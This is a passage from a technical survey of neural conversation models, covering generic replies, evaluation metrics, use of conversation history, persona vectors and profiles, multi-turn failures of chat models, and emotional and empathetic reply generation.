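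Their model therefore makes one random choice per reply. A small network uses the conversation so far to compute the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The program draws a vector z from this distribution, and the decoder uses it throughout the reply. The vector is called a latent variable because the data contain no label for it. Ideally, it represents something like the topic or mood. Different draws might lead to replies about going out or staying in, and beam search then only has to find good wording for that choice.

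The difficulty is that nobody knows which z goes with which reply in the training data. During training, a second network, Q, estimates z after seeing the real reply as well as the conversation. The training maximizes a lower bound on the log probability of the reply w given the conversation c:

log P(w | c) ≥ E_Q[log P(w | z, c)] − KL[Q(z | w, c) ‖ P(z | c)]

The first term is high if z helps predict the reply. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q's estimate differs from the distribution based on the conversation alone. This term is needed because Q uses the real reply, which isn't available when the system is in use. However, the model can easily reduce the second term to zero by ignoring z. To prevent this, Serban and colleagues hid a quarter of the previous words from the decoder, to make it rely more on z, and introduced the second term gradually.

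They compared the model with an ordinary LSTM and with a version of their own model without z. In tests on Twitter conversations, judges could choose either reply or neither:

| Opponent | Conversation so far | Preferred latent-variable model | Preferred opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | At least 20 tokens | 32.3% | 42.5% |
| LSTM | At least 80 tokens | 41.9% | 36.8% |
| Same model without z | At least 20 tokens | 42.0% | 31.9% |
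| Same model without z | At least 80 tokens | 41.5% | 29.4% |

Serban and colleagues blame the judging method for the latent-variable model's loss to the LSTM. A generic reply is acceptable almost anywhere, so it does well when judges see one reply at a time, while a longer, more specific reply has more chances to contain a mistake. In one conversation about wanting an iPad, the LSTM wrote "i want one!!!!" and the latent-variable model wrote "that's what i'm thinking. i'm going to buy a new one." Someone talking to the LSTM for an hour would presumably get bored, but the test could not measure this. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had told their judges to prefer specific replies, so the two sets of preferences measure different things, and neither comes from judging a whole conversation.

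The latent variable also only slightly narrowed the gap between the models' replies and people's. Serban and colleagues estimated the information in each reply from how rare its words were. On Twitter, replies averaged 76 bits for the LSTM, 78 for the model without the latent variable and 85 for the model with it. People's replies averaged 167 bits, but were also much longer. On technical support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system, adding the variable lowered the figure from 83 to 71 bits, although the words were slightly rarer on average.

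### Imitating conversation with shuffled translations

All these remedies accept or work around the trained model's tendency to produce generic replies. Wu and colleagues tried to show mathematically that the tendency comes from the training itself. They split the probability of a reply into the probability of choosing its set of words and the probability of putting them in that order. If a message has many different replies, the words they share, such as "film" in the Metropolis example, get a higher probability than words that occur in only one, such as "director". They argue that the word order of most specific replies depends mainly on grammar and hardly at all on the message.

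But the first step treats the words of a reply as independent of each other once the message is known. A decoder predicts each word from the ones before it, so it can make "director" very likely after "Fritz is really a good". The training loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match people's, so with unlimited data and a large enough network, training would not make generic replies more common than they are among people. In practice, most messages are new, and a model has to combine what it learned from the replies to similar messages. Many of the replies that similar messages share are generic. To reduce generic replies, Wu and colleagues added a penalty during training that lowers the scores of irrelevant replies.

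Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested the one-to-many explanation in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* They reasoned that if the explanation was right, a translation model should also produce dull output once its sources no longer determined its targets. They trained an attention model on 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences, after randomly shuffling the German sentences among a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on 221,000 pairs from film dialogue.

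Researchers measured the length of the output and its entropy, which is low when a model keeps repeating the same few words. In the reference texts, the entropy was 8.91 for dialogue and 10.2 for translation.

| Training data | BLEU | Length, % of reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 1.84 | 81.3 | 7.92 |
| Translation, not shuffled | 27.2 | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 24.4 | 97.9 | 9.81 |
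| Translation, 50% shuffled | 21.1 | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 17.2 | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 0.024 | 74.0 | 4.46 |

Length and entropy fell at every step, as Wei and colleagues had predicted. The shuffled models all had the same design and amount of data, so the shuffling must have caused the decline. The words in the output also became more common.

However, about three quarters of the total loss in length came in the last step, from 75% to full shuffling. With 75% of the pairs shuffled, the translations were still 92.6% of the reference length, well above the 81.3% for dialogue. This is probably because a source sentence is still paired with its real translation a quarter of the time and otherwise with any one of millions of unrelated sentences. The real translation therefore remains by far the most likely output, and the search finds it. After full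 shuffling, the source carries no information about the translation, so the model can only produce whatever is most probable in German generally.

Neither situation is much like conversation, where a message has several good replies, all related to it. The experiment shows that a translation model produces dull output when the link between source and target disappears completely. It is weaker evidence that the looser link between messages and replies has the same effect. A closer imitation of conversation would pair each source sentence with several different but related targets.

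The comparison with film dialogue is also weak because the translation models had about 26 times as much data. Even with 75% of the translation pairs shuffled, about 1.45 million correct pairs remained, more than six times the number of dialogue pairs. Some of the dialogue model's dullness may therefore have come from its small training set.

Earlier research had found that a translation model's hidden states encode the position in the sentence, which helps the model produce translations of the right length. Wei and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could predict this position from the decoder's hidden states, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.87 for normal translation, between 0.62 and 0.72 for the partly shuffled data, and only 0.17 for dialogue. With full shuffling, the score should also have been low, but it rose to 0.85 for the decoder and 0.99 for the encoder.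 Wei and colleagues had no good explanation. The fully shuffled model's hidden states evidently contained information about length, yet the model still wrote short sentences, so it may not have become dull in the same way as the dialogue model.

### Why one reference reply is not enough

The one-to-many problem also makes it hard to tell whether a remedy works. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The reply "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is also good, but its BLEU score is zero.

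To find out how often this matters, Liu and colleagues had 25 computer science volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5, and excluded two who agreed too little with the others. Each of the 20 Twitter conversations and 20 Ubuntu support chats had five replies: a random one, three from different systems and one by a person. They then calculated how closely each automatic score followed the ratings. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the replies in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

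| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word sequences | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word sequences | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers with the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

METEOR, another translation measure, also counts synonyms as matches, and ROUGE comes from research on summaries. The measure based on word vectors compares the average vector of the reply with that of the reference, so it can recognize related words. None of the automatic measures correlated significantly with the volunteers' ratings on Ubuntu. The volunteers agreed closely with each other, so disagreement about what makes a good reply can't explain the weak correlations.

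Only four replies had any real four-word overlap with the reference. The correlation of 0.34 for the four-word version of BLEU comes from smoothing, a small adjustment that keeps the score from being zero and lets shorter matches count. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the" from the Twitter replies, the correlation for the two-word version fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so part of it had come from words that carry little content.

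Measures based on word vectors produce different errors. In one example, a Twitter user said they were sadder than ever and offered to explain, and the reference reply offered to listen. The vector measures gave a high score to the reply "i 'm just so happy for you", probably because the vector for "happy" is similar to the one for "welcome", which was in the reference.

The study was small, with 100 replies from each source, and it tested scores for single replies. BLEU averages over a whole test set and may do better there. Ritter and colleagues had found that it usually ranked whole systems in the same order as judges did. More reference replies would also help. Li and colleagues used several for each Twitter message but only one for each line of film dialogue. Even so, their gains in BLEU are much less convincing than the judges' preferences, especially since they had chosen their weights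 to maximize BLEU.

### Sameness in chat models

Current chat models rarely answer "I don't know" when asked their name, but they often give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times, using nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The researchers converted the answers to vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto, word for word.

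Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures have no proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request will always have something in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded this threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody had collected people's answers to the same requests, so it's unclear whether the models repeat themselves more than a group of people would.

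The clearest example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Sculptors (18.4%) and pickpockets (16.4%) were more common than weavers (13.6%), and many other metaphors appeared less often. The percentages total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates how uniform the answers usually are.

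Searching for the likeliest reply, the main cause of the generic replies of 2015, can't explain this, because Jiang and colleagues drew the answers at random. If a river turns up in four answers out of five, the models' probabilities must be concentrated on rivers, and excluding improbable words can account for only part of that. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but mention similar training data and the use of text from other models as possible ones. Another possible cause is that, after chat models have learned to predict text, developers train them towards answers that score highly with human raters or with models of their preferences. If the scoring favours one kind of answer, this training could concentrate the probabilities on it, much as beam search picks out a single reply. Jiang and colleagues found that such scoring models matched human ratings less well on answers people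 disagreed about.

The sameness is also of a different kind. Models gave "I don't know" in reply to many messages, whereas "time is a river" keeps coming up in reply to one message, and hardly anyone would say it in answer to anything else. Its general probability p(T) is therefore very low, and Li and colleagues' penalty would still rank it first. In both cases, the models can produce other answers. Li and colleagues got more specific replies out of a model without retraining it, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt was enough to make chat models' answers measurably more varied.

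## How much of the conversation the models used, 2015 to 2020

A translator can usually work one sentence at a time because each sentence contains most of the information needed to translate it. But a message in a conversation may mean little on its own, like the "What?!" to which Shin and colleagues added words from earlier turns. Even a message that looks complete may need context. *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog* (Lan and Wei, 2020) gives the example of "How should i tell my mom?", which one person asks after a perfect score on a test and another after failing an exam. A model that receives only the question cannot distinguish the two cases and may answer "Give her a surprise!" to both.

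The simplest way to use more of the conversation is to join the earlier turns and the latest message into one long input, with a marker between turns. The encoder-decoder needs no changes and processes the input like a longer sentence to translate. Several groups expected a model to do better if its design reflected the division of a conversation into turns.

### One network for words and one for turns

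Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, used three recurrent networks. The encoder reads turn m word by word, and its last hidden state becomes the vector for that turn, u_m. A context network then takes in one vector per turn and updates its own hidden state, c_m:

c_m = f(c_{m−1}, u_m)

Here f is a gated recurrent unit. The decoder generates the next turn using c_m, which summarizes the conversation so far. Serban's team later added a latent variable to this hierarchical encoder-decoder.

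The design shortens the path from early turns to the reply. In a conversation of ten 18-word turns, about the average length in the team's data, a plain recurrent network has to carry information from the first word through about 180 steps before it starts the reply. In the hierarchical model, the path is about 18 steps through the encoder and ten through the context network, so the gradient is less likely to vanish. Serban and colleagues also hoped the context network would keep track of the topics the two speakers had in common.

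The model was trained on 196,308 three-turn exchanges from film scripts. For comparison, an ordinary recurrent network was trained on the same turns joined together. Some models were also pretrained on 5.5 million question-answer pairs from subtitles.

| Model | Perplexity, all three turns | Perplexity, third turn only |
|---|---|---|
| Best model that counts word sequences | 53.30 | 53.34 |
| Joined turns | 35.63 | 35.30 |
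| Hierarchical | 36.59 | 36.26 |
| Joined turns, pretrained | 27.09 | 26.67 |
| Hierarchical, pretrained | 27.14 | 26.60 |
| Hierarchical, pretrained, reading each turn in both directions | 26.81 | 26.31 |

The last column is the better test because only the third turn has two earlier turns to draw on. Without pretraining, the hierarchical model did slightly worse than the network that read joined turns, and with pretraining the two were about equal. The best hierarchical model was ahead by 0.36, but that lead may have come from reading in both directions, which the team didn't try with joined turns. Pretraining made a far larger difference, even though its examples had only two turns, so a model couldn't learn from them how to use longer conversations.

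Serban and colleagues thought the more complex model had too little data, and expected it to outperform the simpler one with more data and longer conversations. Three-turn conversations are a poor test of the design because the path it shortens is already only about 36 steps long.

### Attention with intention

Yao, Zweig and Peng (2015), in *Attention with Intention for a Neural Network Conversation Model*, combined a similar hierarchy with attention. They started from a linguistic theory in which a conversation moves through a series of purposes. In a helpdesk chat, for instance, the user describes a problem, the agent tries to solve it and the user acknowledges the help. An "intention network" is meant to track this progress. At each turn, it updates its hidden state using the encoder's summary of the new message and the decoder's final state from the previous reply. The decoder starts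 from the intention network's state and uses attention to draw on individual words of the new message, but earlier turns can influence the reply only through summary vectors.

Yao and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 helpdesk chats. On 500 others, its perplexity was 30.8 with hidden states of 50 numbers and 22.1 with 200. They didn't test a model without the intention network, so these figures show only that a larger network predicted the chats better. Their other evidence was a sample chat in which they wrote that the flow of intentions was clear. The chat does move from a problem to questions, an offer of paid support and a goodbye. But when the user asks "what is the next step", the model says it will prepare the offers, which it had also said several turns earlier, and it later thanks the user twice for contacting the helpdesk. A follow-up by the same group, *An Attentional Neural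 Conversation Model with Improved Specificity* (2016), kept this design.

### Hierarchy or joined turns?

Early comparisons of the two approaches gave conflicting results. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes one in which hierarchical models were generally better and context made replies longer and more varied. Lan and Wei then trained six hierarchical models and two that read joined turns, using the same settings and four collections of English conversations. Nearly all the hierarchical models did worse. The exception was a model whose decoder could attend to individual words in every turn, instead of only to one vector per turn. When Lan and Wei added word-level attention to the other hierarchical models, they outperformed the models that read joined turns.

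This resembles the fixed-vector bottleneck in translation. A single vector for "Oh, I failed the exam" may preserve the topic of exams but lose the word "failed", which the right reply depends on. However, Lan and Wei used only automatic scores, because they considered human judgements too expensive for so many comparisons.

Adding the previous turn to the input did not always help. In *Context-Aware Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Conversational Systems*, Christensen, Johnsrud and colleagues (2018) trained models on Ubuntu support chats and had people, mainly technology students, rate the replies from 1 to 5. An attention model that received only the latest message averaged 3.08. Putting the previous reply in front of the message lowered the score to 2.92. The best version, at 3.25, started each reply from the decoder's final state in the previous one, which carried information forward without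 lengthening the input. Real replies scored 4.1. In a separate test on film subtitles, the team carried the state over when generating replies but not during training, and the score barely changed (3.32 compared with 3.29).

### Vectors for speakers

Giving a model more of the conversation doesn't by itself stop it from contradicting itself about details such as its job or home. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) report that their ordinary encoder-decoder, trained on 25 million Twitter exchanges, answered "I live in Los Angeles" when asked where it lived, "I live in Madrid" when asked for the city, and "England, you?" when asked for the country.

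To reduce such contradictions, they gave each Twitter user i a vector, v_i, which the decoder receives along with every word. In a plain recurrent network, this would add one term to the usual update:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + V v_i)

The team used LSTMs, where the user's vector, v_i, also affects the gates. Training adjusts v_i to help predict that user's replies, so nobody has to label the user's age or country. Users who write similar replies end up with similar vectors. If one British user has said that they live in the UK, the model can therefore give a similar answer for another British user, even if nobody ever asked that user where they live.

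The data came from 74,003 users who each took part in at least 60 exchanges. Speaker vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2 and raised BLEU from 0.92 to 1.12. When Li and colleagues also reranked the replies to avoid generic ones, speaker vectors raised BLEU from 1.41 to 1.66.

"A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model" tested consistency with 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. Five judges compared the systems' answers to each pair and decided which system contradicted itself less. Excluding ties, they favoured the model with speaker vectors in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Answering as one user, the model consistently said it was 18, lived in London and studied business. Answering as another, it said it lived in Jakarta but came from England, and gave two different ages and subjects of study. A speaker vector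 makes some answers more likely than others, but it doesn't record which answers the model has already given.

A second version combined the speaker's vector with one for the person being addressed, since people talk differently to different people. The team trained it on scripts of the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. In reply to a character named Emily, it wrote "Of course, I love you, Emily." But its BLEU score was 1.83, only 0.01 higher than with speaker vectors alone. The model with neither vector scored 1.60.

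### Written profiles

A speaker vector has to be learned from many examples of a person's replies, and nobody can read or edit it. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with a short profile in plain English, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming. My father used to work for Ford." Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 1,155 profiles. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing the character in a randomly chosen profile and trying to get to know the other. The resulting dataset, PersonaChat, has 10,907 conversations.

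People tend to repeat the wording of a profile, which would let a model do well just by matching words. Zhang and colleagues therefore had workers rewrite every profile without reusing its main words. For instance, "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

The profile's effect depended heavily on how the model received it. Putting it in front of the conversation raised an encoder-decoder's perplexity from 38.08 to 40.53. When the model instead stored each profile sentence as a vector and the decoder used attention to choose among them, perplexity fell to 34.54. Most of the benefit depended on words the profile shared with the conversation. With the rewritten profiles, the attention model's perplexity was 38.21, no better than with no profile. A retrieval model that had to pick the real reply from 20 candidates succeeded 31.8% of the time without a profile, 50.9%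 with the original one and 35.4% with the rewritten one.

Workers also chatted with the systems and rated them from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they saw two profiles and guessed which belonged to their partner:

| Partner | Consistency | Engagingness | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, no profile | 2.98 | 3.18 | 51% |
| Generative model with profile | 3.14 | 3.13 | 72% |
| Retrieval model, no profile | 3.36 | 3.88 | 59% |
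| Retrieval model with profile | 3.44 | 3.50 | 81% |
| Another person | 4.36 | 4.25 | 95% |

The profiles clearly influenced what the models wrote, since workers recognized them much more often than they would have by chance. The gains in consistency, 0.16 and 0.08, could easily be chance, because each figure comes from 100 conversations with widely varying ratings. The retrieval model's loss in engagingness is larger and less likely to be chance. One possible reason for it is that a model with a profile produces more statements about itself and fewer questions about its partner.

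### The same architecture on both tasks

Hierarchies and profiles gave the models more information, but didn't show how the models used it. Hu, Le and colleagues (2020) trained the same two-layer LSTM with attention on translation and on conversation, and compared the results in *Translation vs. Dialogue*.

They began with text written by people. Their translation test sets had four human translations of each sentence, and for conversation they had four doctoral students reply to 300 messages. They scored each translation or reply against the others of the same source sentence or message. The translations scored 42.63 BLEU and the replies only 8.59. A dialogue system that replied as well as these students would therefore get a score that would look like failure in translation.

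To compare attention in the two tasks, Hu and colleagues measured how much the weights change from one output word to the next. Let p_t be the set of weights over the source words when the model writes output word t, and let p̄ be the average of these sets over all m output words. The measure is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

D = (1/m) Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) ln [p_t(i) / p̄(i)]

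If the weights are the same for every output word, D is 0. If a translation has three words and each puts all its weight on a different source word, the average weight on each source word is 1/3, so D is ln 3, or about 1.10. If a reply has two words, and the weights on the message's two words are 0.6 and 0.4 for the first and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, D is only 0.02.

Over 2,000 test pairs, the average was 1.202 for translation and 0.036 for conversation. In conversation, nearly all the words of a reply attended to the same few words of the message. Shorter outputs can't explain the lower average for conversation, because even a four-word reply could reach ln 4, or 1.39.

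The attention vector therefore stayed almost constant throughout the reply, much like a single summary of the message. This may be one reason Vinyals and Le found no significant improvement from attention on subtitles. The weights show at most which parts of the message influenced the reply as a whole, not an alignment between words. In translation, the model made better predictions when its attention was concentrated on a few source words, but in conversation the correlation between concentration and prediction quality was below 0.03, so focused attention was no sign of a good reply. The dialogue model did use the message, however, since its predictions were more sensitive to small changes in the attention vector than to changes in the decoder's hidden state.

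### Scrambling the earlier turns

Hu and colleagues studied replies to single messages. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested whether models use earlier turns. They trained models on ordinary conversations and then damaged the input during testing. If shuffling the turns barely changes the perplexity of the real reply, their order can't have mattered much to the model's prediction.

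The table gives the results for DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 everyday conversations. The first row is the normal perplexity, and the others show how much each change added to it:

| Input | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged conversation | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Latest message only | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Turns shuffled | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
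| Latest message removed | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Words shuffled within every turn | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| All nouns removed | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |

Even removing the message that the reply answers raised perplexity by only 8 to 16%. The plain LSTM predicted replies almost as well from the latest message alone, so it can't have used the earlier turns much. Removing those turns hurt both models with attention more. The transformer predicted the replies best, but word order made almost no difference to it. On PersonaChat, shuffling the words raised its perplexity by only 0.01. The LSTM with attention was more sensitive to word order, but shuffling didn't always change its replies. In a conversation about buying a silk coat, it wrote "How much is it?" whether or not the preceding words were in order.

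The models could use earlier turns when a task depended on them. In one dataset, two people compare lists of friends to find the one they have in common. Removing all but the latest message raised perplexity from 10.60 to 42.73 for the LSTM with attention and from 10.63 to 30.74 for the transformer. The plain LSTM's perplexity rose less, from 14.17 to 15.61. In artificial restaurant bookings, where the steps follow a fixed order, shuffling the turns raised perplexity from below 1.3 to above 40 for both LSTMs, but by only 0.38 for the transformer.

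A small change in perplexity is not always a fault, since the reply may not depend on the missing information. *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes a system that got 78.6% of its outputs exactly right with one turn of history, 82.6% with two and 84.5% with four. Most of its examples needed fewer than two turns. A large change is also ambiguous, because a model may handle unfamiliar, scrambled text badly. The models Sankar and colleagues tested were also small, and their transformer had only two layers because a larger one overfitted the data.

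### Instructions spread over several turns

Current chat models receive the whole conversation with each new message, and developers train them on complete transcripts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models combine details from different turns. They split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming and arithmetic, into pieces. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt every hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other details one turn at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours, and then has to correct itself.

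Across 15 models and six tasks, spreading the instructions over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. Giving the same reworded instructions as a list in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording caused little of the drop. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, solved 91.7% of the arithmetic problems in their original form, 89.7% as a list and 70.7% over several turns.

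Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate ability from luck. The score in a model's best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. They tended to guess the missing details and give a complete answer too early, then build on that answer after the user had supplied the real details.

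In a test that separates this problem from forgetting, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when the user repeated all the details in a final message. The model scored 90.9 when it received the same details with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier turns themselves must have lowered the score. In 2019, by contrast, earlier turns often had too little influence on the models.

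Newer models still have the problem, though it varies by model and task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that spreading a task over several turns lowered the average accuracy of eight models by 36.3 percentage points. Adding discussion that didn't change the task lowered it by another 4.4 points. But on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn version. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found similar differences between models when a user repeatedly asked for clarification. On answerable questions, GPT and Claude were still 97% accurate in the fourth turn, while DeepSeek fell from 95% to 37%.

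Removing the earlier conversation often helps. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models. Starting over from a consolidated version of the user's requirements beat keeping the full conversation in 33 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 15.9 points. The effect was larger in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used older models and much longer conversations. After turn 20, the models' accuracy on easy questions was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with a checked summary.

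The simulated user may make models look worse than they would with real people. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that this user never corrects a wrong assumption, whereas a person told "three hours" might point out that the snowballs melt. It attributes the drop to models misreading what users want, not to a lack of ability. But scores also fall in conversations based on real ones. On patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the second follow-up, though follow-up questions may be harder.

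Training can reduce the problem without a new architecture. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models recovered most of the lost accuracy after training on how they themselves respond when given the whole instruction at once. The result held for five models, but the tests had only about 100 instructions per task.

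## Emotion in generated replies, 2017 to 2026

A model with access to the whole conversation still has to produce a reply with the right emotional tone. A translator normally keeps the emotion of the source, but a reply often has to answer one emotion with a different one. If someone writes, "My grandmother died last night," the reply "I can't stop crying, I miss her so much" echoes the grief, as a translation would, but it sounds as if the wrong person is grieving. "Was that before or after the storm?" is on topic but ignores the grief. "I'm so sorry. Were you close to her?" responds to the grief with concern.

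### Choosing an emotion for the reply

*Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017) added emotion to an encoder-decoder with attention. The model, ECM, takes a message and one of six emotion categories for the reply: angry, disgust, happy, like, sad or other. When a user complained about arriving late because of traffic on their "worst day ever", an ordinary encoder-decoder replied, "You were late." ECM replied "I am always here to support you" in the "like" category, "It's depressing" in "sad" and "The traffic is too bad!" in "angry".

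Each category has a learned vector, which the decoder receives with every word, much as earlier models received a vector for the speaker. But this vector stays the same throughout the reply, and Zhou and colleagues thought that constant pressure towards an emotion could damage the grammar. They therefore added an internal memory, which starts with a full supply of the emotion and loses some of it with each word. If M_t is the memory at word t, and g_t is a gate with values between 0 and 1, the update is:

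M_{t+1} = g_t ⊙ M_t

If one gate multiplies the emotion memory by 0.7 at each word, only about 6% of the original memory remains after eight words. A second gate controls how much of the memory the decoder uses at each step. Training penalizes any emotion left in the memory at the end of the reply, so the model learns to express all of it by then.

The third addition, the external memory, divides the vocabulary into emotional words, such as "lovely", and ordinary words, such as "person". At each step, the model computes the probability α of using an emotional word, and a separate softmax for each list:

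P(emotional word) = α × P_e(word)

P(ordinary word) = (1 − α) × P_g(word)

If α is 0.3 and "lovely" has a probability of 0.5 among the emotional words, its overall probability is 0.15.

The training data needed an emotion label for every reply. Zhou and colleagues started with 23,105 Weibo sentences that people had labelled, removed two rare emotions (fear and surprise), and trained a classifier on the rest. The best version was 62.3% accurate. They used it to label about 4.4 million replies from Shang and colleagues' Weibo data. If it was equally accurate there, more than a third of the labels were wrong.

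The same classifier then checked whether ECM's replies expressed the requested emotion. Three human judges also rated replies to 200 posts, with up to 2 points for content:

| Model | Requested emotion, according to classifier | Requested emotion, according to judges | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder-decoder | 17.9% | 15.2% | 1.255 |
| With emotion vector only | 72.4% | 36.3% | 1.256 |
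| ECM | 77.3% | 42.4% | 1.299 |

The ordinary model never received the requested emotion, so it was bound to do badly on this measure. The better comparison is with the model that had only the emotion vector, which ECM beat by a modest margin. The judges also found the requested emotion much less often than the classifier did. One likely reason is that ECM learned from the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones, so the classifier scored replies that reproduced its mistakes as correct.

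Judges recognized the intended emotion in about 70% of the replies meant to express happiness or liking, but in only 31% of those meant to express sadness, 22% for anger and 19% for disgust. ECM also scored lower on content than the simpler models for anger and disgust, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to a lack of training data. That may explain the result for anger, but disgust had more than twice as many training replies as happiness.

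A person or another program has to tell ECM which category of emotion to show. Zhou and colleagues justified this by pointing out that a sad story might draw sympathy from a friend, anger from an irritable stranger and pleasure from an enemy. This is another instance of the one-to-many problem, and the category narrows down the possible replies. But for the message about the grandmother, the hard part is knowing that it calls for sympathy. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a later system could choose the emotion most common in replies to messages with the same emotion.

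### Learning from sympathetic listeners

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, collected conversations from which a model could learn this choice. They hired 810 workers on Mechanical Turk, who each picked one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud" or "lonely", and described a time they had felt that way. The program steered workers towards the emotions that others had chosen least. The workers then chatted in pairs, taking turns to tell their story and to listen. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the description, and had to work out the feeling from the conversation. The dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, has 24,850 conversations, with an average of just over four turns each.

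The models, which took the listener's part, were transformers that had first learned to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. Some generated their replies and others retrieved them from a stored set. The best retrieval models used BERT, a pretrained encoder from Google. Judges rated the replies from 1 to 5, with at least 100 ratings per model:

| Model | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
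|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Reddit only | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generative, further training on EmpatheticDialogues | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Retrieval from Reddit | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Same model, retrieval from EmpatheticDialogues | 3.45 | 3.55 | 4.47 |
| Same, with further training | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
| BERT retrieval, further training | 3.71 | 3.76 | 4.58 |
| BERT retrieval, further training and topic label | 4.03 | 3.98 | 4.65 |
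| Replies by people | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

The models trained on Reddit already generated or retrieved fairly fluent English, so poor fluency does not explain their low empathy scores. When a user said that someone had come to their door with a gun, the generative model replied, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." After further training, it replied, "Oh no! What did you do?"

Giving the first retrieval model a different set of replies to choose from raised its empathy score from 2.82 to 3.45 without further training. The new replies came from workers told to be empathetic, so much of the improvement came from kinder replies rather than better recognition of the user's feelings.

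Rashkin and colleagues tested whether giving a model the user's emotion improves its replies. They used a classifier to predict the emotion and put the label in front of the text, as in "proud I finally got promoted!" This raised the BERT model's empathy score from 3.71 to 3.93, but a general topic label, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, raised it to 4.03. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the two labels are too close to rank, and there is no sign that the emotion information itself helped. In the generative model, both labels slightly lowered the score, and with the topic label the model answered a message about a gun with "I'm glad to hear that."

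A single empathy score combines several abilities, and a system can have one without another. It may recognize that a user is sad but fail to write a fitting reply, and even a well-worded reply may not help the user in the long term. More recent research has tested these abilities separately.

### Recognizing an emotion

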